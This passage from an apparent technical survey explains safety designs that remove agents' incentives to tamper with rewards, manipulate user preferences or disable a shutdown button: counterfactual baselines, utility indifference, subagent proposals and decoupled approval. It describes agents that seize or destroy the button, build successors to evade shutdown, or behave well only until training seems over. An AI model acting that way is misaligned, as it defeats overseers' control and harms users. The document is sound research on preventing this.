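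If the system measured Bob's preferences again before each decision, it could adapt when he changed his mind for reasons other than its influence. But each new baseline would also include any changes the system had already caused by accident. Similarly, the barging agent takes the short way once it has pushed someone into the river by mistake.

### Freezing the reward function

The delicate state can also be the program that computes the agent's reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a design that they call current-reward-function optimization and trace back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007. Let $\Theta_t$ stand for the settings of the reward function at step $t$. An ordinary agent at step $k$ maximizes the rewards it will actually receive, and so gains by changing the later settings. The modified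 agent scores every future state with the reward function it has now:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The test case is a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between $-1$ and $+1$. An ordinary agent sets both rewards to $+1$ and collects everything.

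Freezing the reward function in the sum does not solve this. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because collecting diamonds later would score badly under its present reward function. Its action can still affect the frozen reward along a path through the future reward function and its future actions. A second version of the agent removes this path by planning as if the present reward function would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues note that the first version may still be preferable when protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

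Both versions assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption fails if, for example, the agent can change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

People act on their preferences, so preferences are not private in this sense. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does not pursue it, and he would dislike the life if he did. An assistant that scores outcomes by Derek's present ambition gains by motivating him, since his motivation affects whether he writes. Freezing only the preferences used to evaluate the outcome still gives the assistant credit for this effect. The general path-specific objective uses the frozen value everywhere, including in the rules for what Derek does next. In that calculation he stays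 unmotivated and writes nothing, so motivating him earns no credit.

### Asking what a safe policy would have led to

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the policy baseline with an envelope. Suppose an agent has to maximize whatever reward function is written in the envelope. If somebody wrote it an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If somebody will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. If the agent has to maximize the reward function that somebody would have written in an hour had the agent never been switched on, it again has no influence. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

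Their formal setting is an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it. A learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. They call the process uninfluenceable if the history matters only as evidence about which environment $\mu$ the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

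Here $\eta$ fixes in advance the probability of each reward function in each environment. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns, but they can't change these probabilities.

A weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the expected result of learning be the same under every policy. This still permits some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent is rewarded for winning, but before the toss it can swap the reward functions for white and black. Each reward function keeps its probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent's best policy is to swap them and then lose on purpose, because losing is much easier than winning.

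Any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the designer adds a default policy $\bar\pi$. For each environment, the new process asks what the old one would have learned under $\bar\pi$:

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\bar\pi}, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

This is a policy baseline in which the learned reward function is the delicate state.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a grid where an agent can ask a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 if "banker" is the right answer, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if "doctor" is the right answer. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The father stands nearer than the mother. The ordinary agent adopts the first answer it hears, and if it never asks, it gives each career half weight. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so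 her answer counts as correct.

| What the agent knows | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Walks to the mother, then to the money: 9.5 | Goes straight to the money: 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money: 4.9 by its own reckoning, −0.1 by the correct reward | Goes straight to the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks the father: 5.2 by its own reckoning, 2.45 by the correct reward | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

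In the second row, the ordinary agent avoids a question because it already knows the unwelcome answer. The last row depends more on the choice of default. Asking the father is a mistake only because the default policy leads to the mother, so whoever chooses the default also decides which parent's answer counts.

Everitt and colleagues apply the same method to the rocks and diamonds example. Under their safe policy, the agent walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it collects diamonds. The prediction is reliable only if the user would make corrections the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. The agent also still has an incentive to learn about the imagined reward function, possibly by forcefully interrogating the user.

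A more practical drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Designers often discover a fault in a reward function by watching an agent exploit it, but a safe policy that exploits nothing would never reveal the fault. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so people must settle a great deal in advance to make one uninfluenceable.

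### Moving recommenders between groups of users

All the methods so far calculate what would happen in an imagined world. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, instead change which system benefits from an action in the real world. Their method, context swapping, trains several recommenders on separate groups of users and moves each recommender to the next group after every step. If a recommender makes its users easier to predict, the next recommender assigned to them gets the benefit.

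Context swapping is designed for systems in which each learner considers only its immediate results, but an outer process, called population-based training, regularly replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. This process can favour learners that benefit from changes they made earlier. In one test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step, so an agent trained only on immediate reward should never cooperate. Under population-based training, agents often did. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in some cases with ten learners and a selection after every step.

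Farquhar and colleagues found that context swapping did not work well in their simulated news recommender. They interpret the method as a restricted policy baseline, in which other groups of users stand in for what would have happened otherwise, and they identify two faults. Each recommender eventually returns to a group it has already influenced, so the incentive weakens but does not disappear. The groups also become less alike over time, whereas a proper baseline would start each time from the users the recommender is currently serving. The default is whatever the other recommenders happen to be doing, and nobody has checked that this is safe. If they all polarise their users, each one inherits polarised users. The method also assumes that the groups do not influence one another, which would be hard to ensure on a social network.

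### Penalizing departures from a baseline

Impact penalties need a baseline too. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use two "safe shifts": the user's initial preferences $u_0$, and the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ that the user would have developed with a recommender that shows random items. The first is a fixed-state baseline and the second a policy baseline. Their recommender maximizes a weighted sum of engagement under the user's actual preferences and under both baselines. Let $V(u)$ be the expected engagement with the items that the user picks, as judged by preferences $u$, and let $u_t$ be the actual preferences. With weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the sum is

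$$V(u_t) + \nu_1 V(u_0) + \nu_2 V(u_t^{\text{rnd}}).$$

The last two terms penalize items that appeal only to a user whose preferences have shifted. But the first term still rewards shifting those preferences, so the recommender keeps an instrumental control incentive over them. Deleting the first term would not fully remove this incentive, because the other two terms score the items users pick, which depend on their shifted preferences.

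With simulated users and equal weights, the penalty changed the results of a recommender trained for long-term engagement as follows.

| Engagement measured by | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender ended up showing items that the original users would on average have slightly disliked. Carroll and colleagues say the penalty reduces engagement slightly, but the reduction is about 30 percent. They got similar results after training the recommender on a model of users learned from 7,500 simulated browsing histories, so a designer may be able to estimate the baselines from logs. But they warn that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways than those of their simulated users.

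### What counts as natural change

Carroll and colleagues would ideally define natural change as the change that happens when people can access all content, process all of it and fully control how their preferences develop. Nobody can observe such people, so the researchers use random recommendations as the baseline instead. But random recommendations also influence preferences. In the simulation, they moved users' preferences away from the region where the engagement-maximizing recommender concentrated them and towards an opposite one.

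Recent work has mostly made the choice of baseline look harder. Kanwal and Tran also propose to limit an AI system's influence by comparing the preferences it produces with those under a reference policy, but they add that the right reference depends on a person's culture and stage of development. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates authentic changes in people's moral judgements from random variation. It argues that authentic changes call for giving more weight to recent answers, while random variation calls for methods that are robust to noise. A state baseline faces the same problem, because its rule should carry authentic changes forward and ignore random variation.

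Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either permitted influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations. They also observed that the mathematics of Bob's case equally describes some cases in which the influence seems welcome. A pupil who dislikes music lessons but would come to love them could have exactly Bob's preferences, with lessons in place of conspiracy theories. Freezing the pupil's present preferences would rule the lessons out.

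## An agent that ignores its effect on its own shutdown button

A designer who uses a policy baseline has to choose a default policy, and a bad choice gives the agent misleading predictions about the delicate state. The designer could instead use the agent's own behaviour as the default. Farquhar and colleagues advise against this, but Olah and Taylor (2016) had proposed it six years earlier in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Chris Olah had the idea, and Jessica Taylor helped formalize it. They wanted an agent that maximizes some quantity as if its actions had no effect through one chosen channel.

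In Olah and Taylor's main example, the channel is a shutdown button. Most goals are harder to reach after a shutdown, so an agent with such a button has a reason to disable it. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a similar problem. A person holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection, which gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator or control the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation instead. Olah and Taylor regard their objective as closely related to this idea.

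### The agent's own behaviour as the baseline

Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the state of the button and $C$ the outcome, which has utility $U(C)$. The agent may act at random, so it chooses a distribution over actions. To compare its present distribution $d$ with an alternative $d'$, it calculates

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big], \quad\text{where}\quad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

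The agent draws an action from its present distribution $d$ and predicts the state of the button from it. It then draws a separate action from an alternative distribution $d'$, sets the button to the predicted state regardless of how this second action would have affected it, and scores the outcome. The distribution $d$ is optimal if no alternative $d'$ gives a higher value of $v_d(d')$ than $d$ itself does. A solution is therefore a fixed point, where the agent's behaviour is a best response to the prediction about the button that this behaviour produces.

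Olah and Taylor illustrate this with a game with four actions. The utility function rewards paperclips if nobody has pressed the shutdown button and rewards shutting down if somebody has.

| Action | Button afterwards | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Pressed, by a human | 10 | 0 |
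| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets 9. For the new agent, no single action is a fixed point. If it always makes 10 paperclips, it predicts that the button will be pressed, in which case it would do better to shut down. If it always shuts down, it predicts that the button won't be pressed, in which case it would do better to make paperclips. An agent that kept switching to its best response would alternate between the two forever.

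Suppose instead that the agent makes 10 paperclips with probability $q$ and otherwise shuts down, so the human presses the button with probability $q$. Making paperclips then scores $10(1-q)$ and shutting down scores $10q$. At $q = 1/2$ both score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. This even mixture is the only fixed point. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists in any such game with finitely many actions, as long as the agent can randomize.

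The agent expects 5 from this mixture but always gets 0, because the human presses the button whenever the agent makes paperclips and doesn't press it whenever the agent shuts down.

### The ten-step paperclip game

A longer version of the game has ten steps. At each step the agent can make a paperclip, press the button, destroy it, or shut down for the rest of the game. A human presses the button once there are eight paperclips, unless the agent has destroyed it. The agent can see whether the human has pressed the button. If nobody ever presses the button, the utility is the number of paperclips. Otherwise it is the number of steps the agent spends shutting down or already shut down.

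Olah and Taylor suggested that the agent could make seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shut down, for an expected utility of 5. A discussion of the post showed that this isn't a fixed point. If the chance of a press is one half whatever the agent does, the agent should make eight paperclips and then look at the button. If the button is unpressed, it can make two more, for a total of 10. If the button is pressed, it can shut down for the last two steps, for a utility of 2. The expected utility of this plan is 6.

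The corrected solution compares plans in which the agent makes $n$ paperclips and then shuts down, or shuts down earlier if it sees that the button is pressed. Let $p$ be the predicted probability that the human presses the button after step 8.

| Plan | Score | Score at $p = 5/9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | $10p$ | 50/9 |
| Make $n$ paperclips, for $n$ up to 8 | $10p + (1-2p)n$ | $(50-n)/9$ |
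| Make 9 paperclips | $9 - 7p$ | 46/9 |
| Make 10 paperclips | $10 - 8p$ | 50/9 |

If $p$ is below 5/9, the best plan is to make 10 paperclips. But an agent that always did this would always trigger the button, so $p$ would be 1. If $p$ is above 5/9, the best plan is to shut down at once, which would make $p$ 0. The two plans tie only when $p$ is exactly 5/9, so the agent has to set out to make 10 paperclips with probability 5/9 and shut down at once with probability 4/9. Pressing or destroying the button wastes a step and scores less.

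The agent expects a score of 50/9, or about 5.6, from either plan by its own measure. If it sets out to make 10 paperclips, the human presses the button after the eighth, and the agent shuts down for the last two steps and scores 2. If it shuts down at once, nobody presses the button and it scores 0. It chooses the paperclip plan with probability 5/9, so its actual average score is $5/9 \times 2 = 10/9$, or about 1.1.

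The prediction of 5/9 is correct as an average over many games, but it is wrong to treat the button as independent of the plan, since the real probability is 1 under one plan and 0 under the other. An ordinary agent, which accounts for this, gets 9 either by destroying the button and making nine paperclips or by pressing it at the first step and then shutting down. Even making seven paperclips and stopping would earn 7, but only because it keeps the human from pressing the button, and the new agent gets no credit for that.

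In return for this loss, the designers get an agent that leaves the button alone and shuts down when it sees that a human has pressed it. But the agent does nothing to avoid provoking the human, and in four games out of nine it produces nothing.

### Ignoring warning signs

The agent also ignores evidence about the button that is unrelated to its own influence. Suppose it sees the result of a fair coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses the button if the coin landed heads, whatever the agent made. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 if it isn't. Any other outcome is worth 0. The obvious policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which earns $(3+2)/2 = 2.5$ on average.

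The agent assigns probability one half to a button press and keeps this estimate after seeing the coin, because the formula draws the button's state separately from everything the agent observes. A paperclip then scores 1.5 and a staple 1 whatever the coin shows, so the agent makes paperclips even after tails and scores an average of 1.5. It ignores the coin because the coin matters only through the button.

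The same fault would matter more if the agent could see people reaching for the button several steps before they pressed it. A well-designed agent might take this as a sign that its goal was wrong and begin a safe shutdown, without trying to influence the people. But under the formula, seeing them reach for the button does not change the agent's prediction.

The general path-specific objective handles the coin correctly. It keeps outside factors the same in the default run and the new one, so if the coin landed heads in one, it also landed heads in the other, and the agent makes a paperclip. The objective can therefore remove the agent's influence on the button without ignoring what the agent has learned about the button.

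### Armstrong's fixed prediction

Armstrong (2016), in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, proposes a simpler way to remove the channel. The designer chooses a second distribution $R'$ over actions, which the agent does not optimize, and uses it to predict the button. The agent then chooses its own distribution $R$ to maximize

$$\sum_a R(a) \sum_b \mathbb{E}[\,u \mid a, b\,]\,P(b), \qquad\text{where}\quad P(b) = \sum_{a'} R'(a')\,P(b \mid a').$$

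This is a policy baseline. There is no fixed point to find, and the agent never has to randomize. But the prediction can be badly wrong about the agent's real situation. One reply to Armstrong's note gives the example of a default policy that acts at random and so never provokes anyone into pressing the button. The real agent would then be confident that nobody will press it and would make no effort to check.

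If the human has pressed the button in the ten-step game, an agent that is making 10 paperclips can gain 2 by checking. The agent values checking at only 0.2 of a paperclip if the default probability of a press is 0.1, and at about 1.1 with Olah and Taylor's prediction of 5/9. The true value of checking under that plan is 2, because the human always presses the button.

One suggested improvement would let the agent update its prediction on everything it has already seen and done, and ignore only the effect of its next action. An agent that had made eight paperclips would then look at the button. But at an early step this agent treats the button as independent of its behaviour, so it may prefer to rewrite itself to keep its current prediction permanently.

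Armstrong's formula also conditions on the state of the button instead of intervening on it, and an agent can exploit the difference. Suppose the agent receives between 1 and 10 pieces of wire at random and turns each into a paperclip or a staple. Paperclips count if the button is unpressed and staples if it is pressed, and the formula gives each state a weight of one half. The agent can raise its score by pressing the button only when it receives 10 pieces. It then makes 10 staples when the button is pressed and an average of 5 paperclips when it is not, so it scores $(10+5)/2 = 7.5$. But it still makes 5.5 useful objects on average, the same as without this trick. If the formula intervenes with $do(B=b)$ instead, the state of the button carries no information about the amount of wire, and the score is 5.5. Olah and Taylor's formula already uses this intervention.

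Armstrong's second post, *Games for factoring out variables* (2016), compares the methods by imagining two players, one who chooses the action that produces the outcome and one who chooses the action that sets the channel. Olah and Taylor's solutions are the symmetric Nash equilibria of this game, meaning that both players use the same distribution and neither can gain by changing it alone. Armstrong's own method fixes the second player's distribution in advance. In reality one agent takes one action, so only the cases where both players choose the same action can occur. The following version of Armstrong's example shows how much the agent can lose as a result.

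| Action producing the outcome | Channel set by "left" | Channel set by "right" | Channel set by "centre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −100 | 101 | 0 |
| Right | 101 | −100 | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Olah and Taylor's agent chooses left and right equally often and expects 0.5. It always gets −100, although it could have got −1 by choosing centre. An agent with a fixed prediction also chooses left or right, whatever the prediction is. Armstrong could have used any number in place of 100, so the loss has no upper limit.

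### Fixing the wish to press the button

A later forum proposal applies the intervention one step earlier in the causal chain. It fixes whether people want to press the button and lets their wish affect the button in the normal way. Let $H$ be 1 if the button gets pressed and the AI shuts down promptly, and let $V$ be the utility function the designers originally gave the AI. The new utility function is

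$$U = H_s + V_f,$$

where $H_s$ is the value of $H$ if, by intervention, a human tries to press the button, and $V_f$ is the value of $V$ if, by intervention, nobody tries.

The proposer would train the AI in a simulator that models physics and people's decisions separately. In some episodes, the designers replace the model of people's decisions with one in which people try to press the button, and reward the AI for shutting down. In the rest, they use a model in which people never try to press it, and reward the AI for achieving $V$. Nothing the AI does in training changes what people want, so it gains nothing by threatening or reassuring them.

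Olah and Taylor's agent has no reason to protect the button, because it treats the button's state as given. Under this proposal, an AI that cuts the wire loses reward in every episode where people try to press the button, so it has a reason to keep the wire connected. It also has a reason to watch people closely for signs of what they want, which the proposer concedes could become invasive. The AI could still get around the button by arranging to restart after shutting down, or by building a second AI without a button to keep pursuing $V$. The proposer would use a separate penalty on the AI's impact to handle these cases.

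### Real wishes have causes

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that the AI could find out which kind of episode it was in. It could frighten people and watch whether they reached for the button. If nobody did, it would know that nobody ever would. The proposer answered that people's wishes could change partway through an episode, so an early test would not tell the AI which kind it was in. Soares replied that the AI would then have a reason to resist shutdown at first, because the change that decides its reward might not have happened yet.

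The proposer suggested rewarding shutdown in every episode in which people try to press the button at any time. Soares restated the idea as an AI that is certain its behaviour does not affect how people's wish to shut it down develops, and that values shutting down if this wish ever becomes strong enough. Soares found no quick way to break this version and agreed that such an AI would see no reason to deceive people about its purposes.

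The larger objection was that training might not produce an AI with this belief, or that the AI might drop the belief once it dealt with real people. Outside the simulator, people try to press the button because of what the AI has just done. An AI capable of advanced science would notice that ordinary cause and effect explains everything in its training except its operators' behaviour. When it later met operators who did react to it, it could conclude that training was over. Its utility function depends on a wish that its actions cannot affect, and it would no longer find one. Its good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence of what it would do next.

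The proposer doubted that the AI would reason this way. In every training episode people's wishes are independent of the AI's actions, so a neural network could learn this as an exception to its general understanding of people. Soares thought that general habits of reasoning would override the exception, because training rewards those habits on so many other tasks. Neither ran an experiment. The proposer's better reply, which is specific to the button, was that the AI shuts down at the first sign that people want it to, so it has little time to gather evidence that they are reacting to it.

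This reply does not extend to an AI that must keep taking instructions, as the proposer accepts in *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*. The example there is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designers secretly pick a dish, simulated people say at random moments that they want it, and the AI gets a reward for serving it. The AI learns to listen because people's remarks are its only evidence about the secret dish. At a real meetup, people object just after the AI suggests something they find unethical. After this happens several times, the AI can infer that its suggestions cause the objections. It then learns nothing about a secret dish from them, so it has no reason to heed them.

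More training would not easily fix this. If a simulated objection follows a suggestion by chance one time in ten, five in a row will happen only once in 100,000 times. A policy that stops listening after five such objections in a row would lose almost no reward in training, but it could fail at its first real meetup.

The obvious remedy is to make the simulated people more realistic by having them respond to the AI's current policy, while giving the AI no credit for influencing those responses. The policy then has to be the best response to the reactions it produces, which is Olah and Taylor's fixed point again. The proposer worried that training would oscillate, as it would in the four-action game, and considered maximizing a different quantity:

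$$u^*(\pi) = u(\pi, \pi) - \max_{p}\, u(p, \pi).$$

The first argument of $u$ is the policy that acts, and the second is the policy that people react to. The difference is never positive, and it is zero only at a fixed point. In the four-action game, always making paperclips gives $0 - 10 = -10$, while the even mixture gives $5 - 5 = 0$. But an AI trained on this difference again optimizes its effect on people's reactions, and the proposer could only hope that the subtraction cancels the incentive.

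### Bets against the button

A false belief about the button can also lead an agent to accept bad bets. Soares noted that anyone could win money from the stop-button AI by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it starts to act frighteningly.

The same problem affects *A shutdown problem proposal*, in which John Wentworth and David Lorell divide the AI into two subagents. One pursues the ordinary goal and acts as though an intervention had left the button unpressed. The other wants to shut down and acts as though an intervention had pressed it. Each can veto any action, in which case the AI takes a default action. Both agree to pursue the ordinary goal if the button is unpressed and to shut down if it is pressed, because each is certain that the button will be in the state that favors it. Before the button is pressed, the second subagent can veto plans that would make a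 later shutdown harder, such as building a successor that resists it. Neither subagent tries to influence the button, but they don't protect it or the people who might press it either. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the AI would not particularly care if its actions happened to kill its operators.

Jessica Taylor pointed out in discussion of the proposal that this AI would bet heavily that the state of the button is independent of whether a human presses it, and would lose to anyone who knew the two were linked. One participant agreed that this was a problem but did not think it necessarily ruled out the design, since an agent that accepts human control will probably be inefficient in some ways. Another objected that a solution to the shutdown problem should not make an agent less capable by having it act on false beliefs. One suggested fix was to add a third subagent that cares only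 about winning bets and uses the true causal model. This would correct the AI's probabilities, but the new subagent might also profit from influencing the button, and nobody in the discussion could say whether it would.

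## Decoupled approval: feedback that the action taken cannot improve

Olah and Taylor's objective draws two actions from the agent's behaviour, one to set the shutdown button and another to earn the score. A real agent takes only one action at a time, so the score it expected could be far from the one it got. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe a practical way to use two draws in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one, asks an overseer to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. If the action it performs inflates the ratings, the higher rating goes to whatever action the agent happened to ask about.

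This method is called decoupled approval. In the usual coupled setup, the agent receives a rating for the same action it performs, so an action that tampers with the ratings can raise its own rating.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

The method builds on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Hugh rates actions higher when he expects better consequences, Arthur can optimize myopically, choosing each action for its own rating without planning for later ratings.

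Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decisions. But Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur can learn to predict the ratings from examples. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any past time, including actions that Arthur never took. Christiano expected Arthur to make "no effort to manipulate these judgments", since Arthur picks the action with the best predicted rating instead of trying to change how Hugh rates. Even so, Christiano would not have wanted to use this version when the stakes were high.

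Designers can build a simple version with ordinary reinforcement learning software by using the rating as the reward and giving no weight to later rewards. The agent then gains nothing by preparing to tamper with later ratings. But if the agent is always rated on the action it has just performed, it still gains from any action that immediately raises that rating.

### A model of feedback that can go wrong

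Reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and rewards. In this model the agent always receives the correct reward, so tampering is impossible. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

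They proved that an agent cannot learn to avoid such errors without some assumption about the form of the corruption. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which the true reward is $1 - r$ instead of $r$ and the corruption hides the difference, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. The robot, for example, cannot tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Over $t$ steps, let the best policy in the original world earn $M$, the worst earn $m$ and the agent's policy earn $G$. In the mirror world, the best policy earns $t - m$ and the agent earns $t - G$. The agent therefore falls short of the best policy by $M - G$ in the original world and by $G - m$ in the mirror world. These shortfalls add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. In the worst case, then, every policy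 has at least half the shortfall of the worst possible policy.

One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. A robot outside the shower could receive feedback about the shower from a sensor that still works. Everitt and colleagues called this decoupled reinforcement learning. In their version the agent gets feedback about a random state, whereas in decoupled approval it gets feedback about its current state, but for an action drawn separately from the one it takes.

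*REALab* (2020) extends the model from rewards to other kinds of feedback and calls the result a corrupt feedback Markov decision process. In state $s$, the agent submits a query $k$, and the overseer responds with true feedback $\delta(s,k)$. By the time the agent reads the response, its action has moved the world to a new state $s'$, so the agent sees

$$\tilde d = c\big(s',\, k,\, \delta(s,k)\big),$$

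where $c$ is the corruption function. Designers can define the task by a true reward that the agent never observes directly. In announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues said that replying "but the agent maximized its given reward function" typically frames tampering the wrong way. In their model, an agent that tampers maximizes its observed feedback and can fail completely at the task.

For decoupled approval, the queries are actions and the feedback is approval. The proofs assume that corruption adds the same amount to every rating in a given state:

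$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}.$$

For example, the agent might press a button that adds 10 points to its score. The number of points added depends on the state the agent's action produces but not on which action the overseer is rating.

### The algorithm and why tampering cancels

The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$, which gives each action a probability. At each step, the algorithm does the following.

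1. Observe the current state $s$.
2. Draw an action $a$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$ and, independently, a query $k$ from the same distribution.
3. Perform $a$, which leads to the next state $s'$.
4. Read the recorded rating of the query, $\tilde d = c(s', k, \delta(s,k))$.
5. Update the policy with $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$.

In the last line, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make $k$ more likely. The size of the change depends on the rating and on the learning rate $\alpha$. The action $a$ does not appear in the update and can affect it only by corrupting the rating. If the algorithm used $k = a$ instead of drawing the two actions separately, it would be the standard coupled algorithm.

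The proof that tampering cancels takes three steps. First replace the recorded rating with $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$. The corruption $c_{s'}$ depends on the action taken, which is independent of the query, so the average update separates into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big].$$

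The last factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all the queries add up to 1 whatever the parameters are:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The average update is therefore the same as if nobody could tamper with the ratings. In the coupled algorithm, the action being rated also causes the corruption, so the average does not separate and the effect of the corruption does not cancel out.

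Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with having the overseer rate every proposed action before the agent performs it. Rating first prevents an action from tampering with its own rating, but the agent has to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval draws the action taken and the action queried independently, so the overseer can rate the queries later.

### Working and tampering

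One of their test cases has only two actions. Working earns an approval of 1, while tampering earns 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the agent records at that step.

| Action performed | Rating if the query is working | Rating if the query is tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

A coupled agent always asks about the action it performs, so it only ever sees a 1 for working and a 10 for tampering. It learns to tamper. A decoupled agent can see all four ratings. If it tampers with probability $p$, its average ratings are

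$$\text{working: } 1 + 10p, \qquad \text{tampering: } 10p.$$

Working stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers.

To see the effect on learning, let $\theta$ be a single number that controls the probability of tampering, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Leaving out the learning rate, the average update to $\theta$ is

$$\text{coupled: } 9p(1-p), \qquad \text{decoupled: } -p(1-p).$$

Coupled learning therefore makes tampering more likely at every $p$ between 0 and 1, and decoupled learning makes it less likely. But the cancellation happens only on average. At $p = 1/2$, the four equally likely updates in decoupled learning are $-0.5$, $0$, $-5.5$ and $5$, which average only $-0.25$. Tampering still adds a lot of noise, so the agent may need many steps to learn from this small average.

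In 95 of 100 runs with random starting values, the decoupled policy-gradient agent favoured working for more than 80 percent of the steps, while the coupled agent did so in none. In the other five runs, the starting values were so unfavourable that the decoupled agent explored too little to learn. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions each, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. They counted an agent as successful if it earned more than 80 percent of the true return achieved by the agent that supplied its approval ratings. Decoupled learning succeeded in all 1,000 worlds and coupled learning in 35 percent of them.

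Farquhar and colleagues include decoupled approval among the earlier proposals that path-specific objectives unify. The delicate state is the process that records the ratings, and the intended path runs from the query through the overseer's approval to the update. The baseline is the agent's own policy, because the action performed is drawn at random from it. That action actually sets the state of the feedback process, so the designer needs no simulator, whereas most of the other methods have to predict what would have happened under a different action. This baseline also avoids the oscillation seen in Olah and Taylor's game, as long as corruption raises all ratings equally, because the ranking of the actions then doesn't depend on what the agent currently does.

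### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning is another common way to train an agent. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,k)$ of the rating of each action in each state, usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes chooses at random to explore. After each rating, it moves the estimate for the query a little closer to what it observed:

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde d.$$

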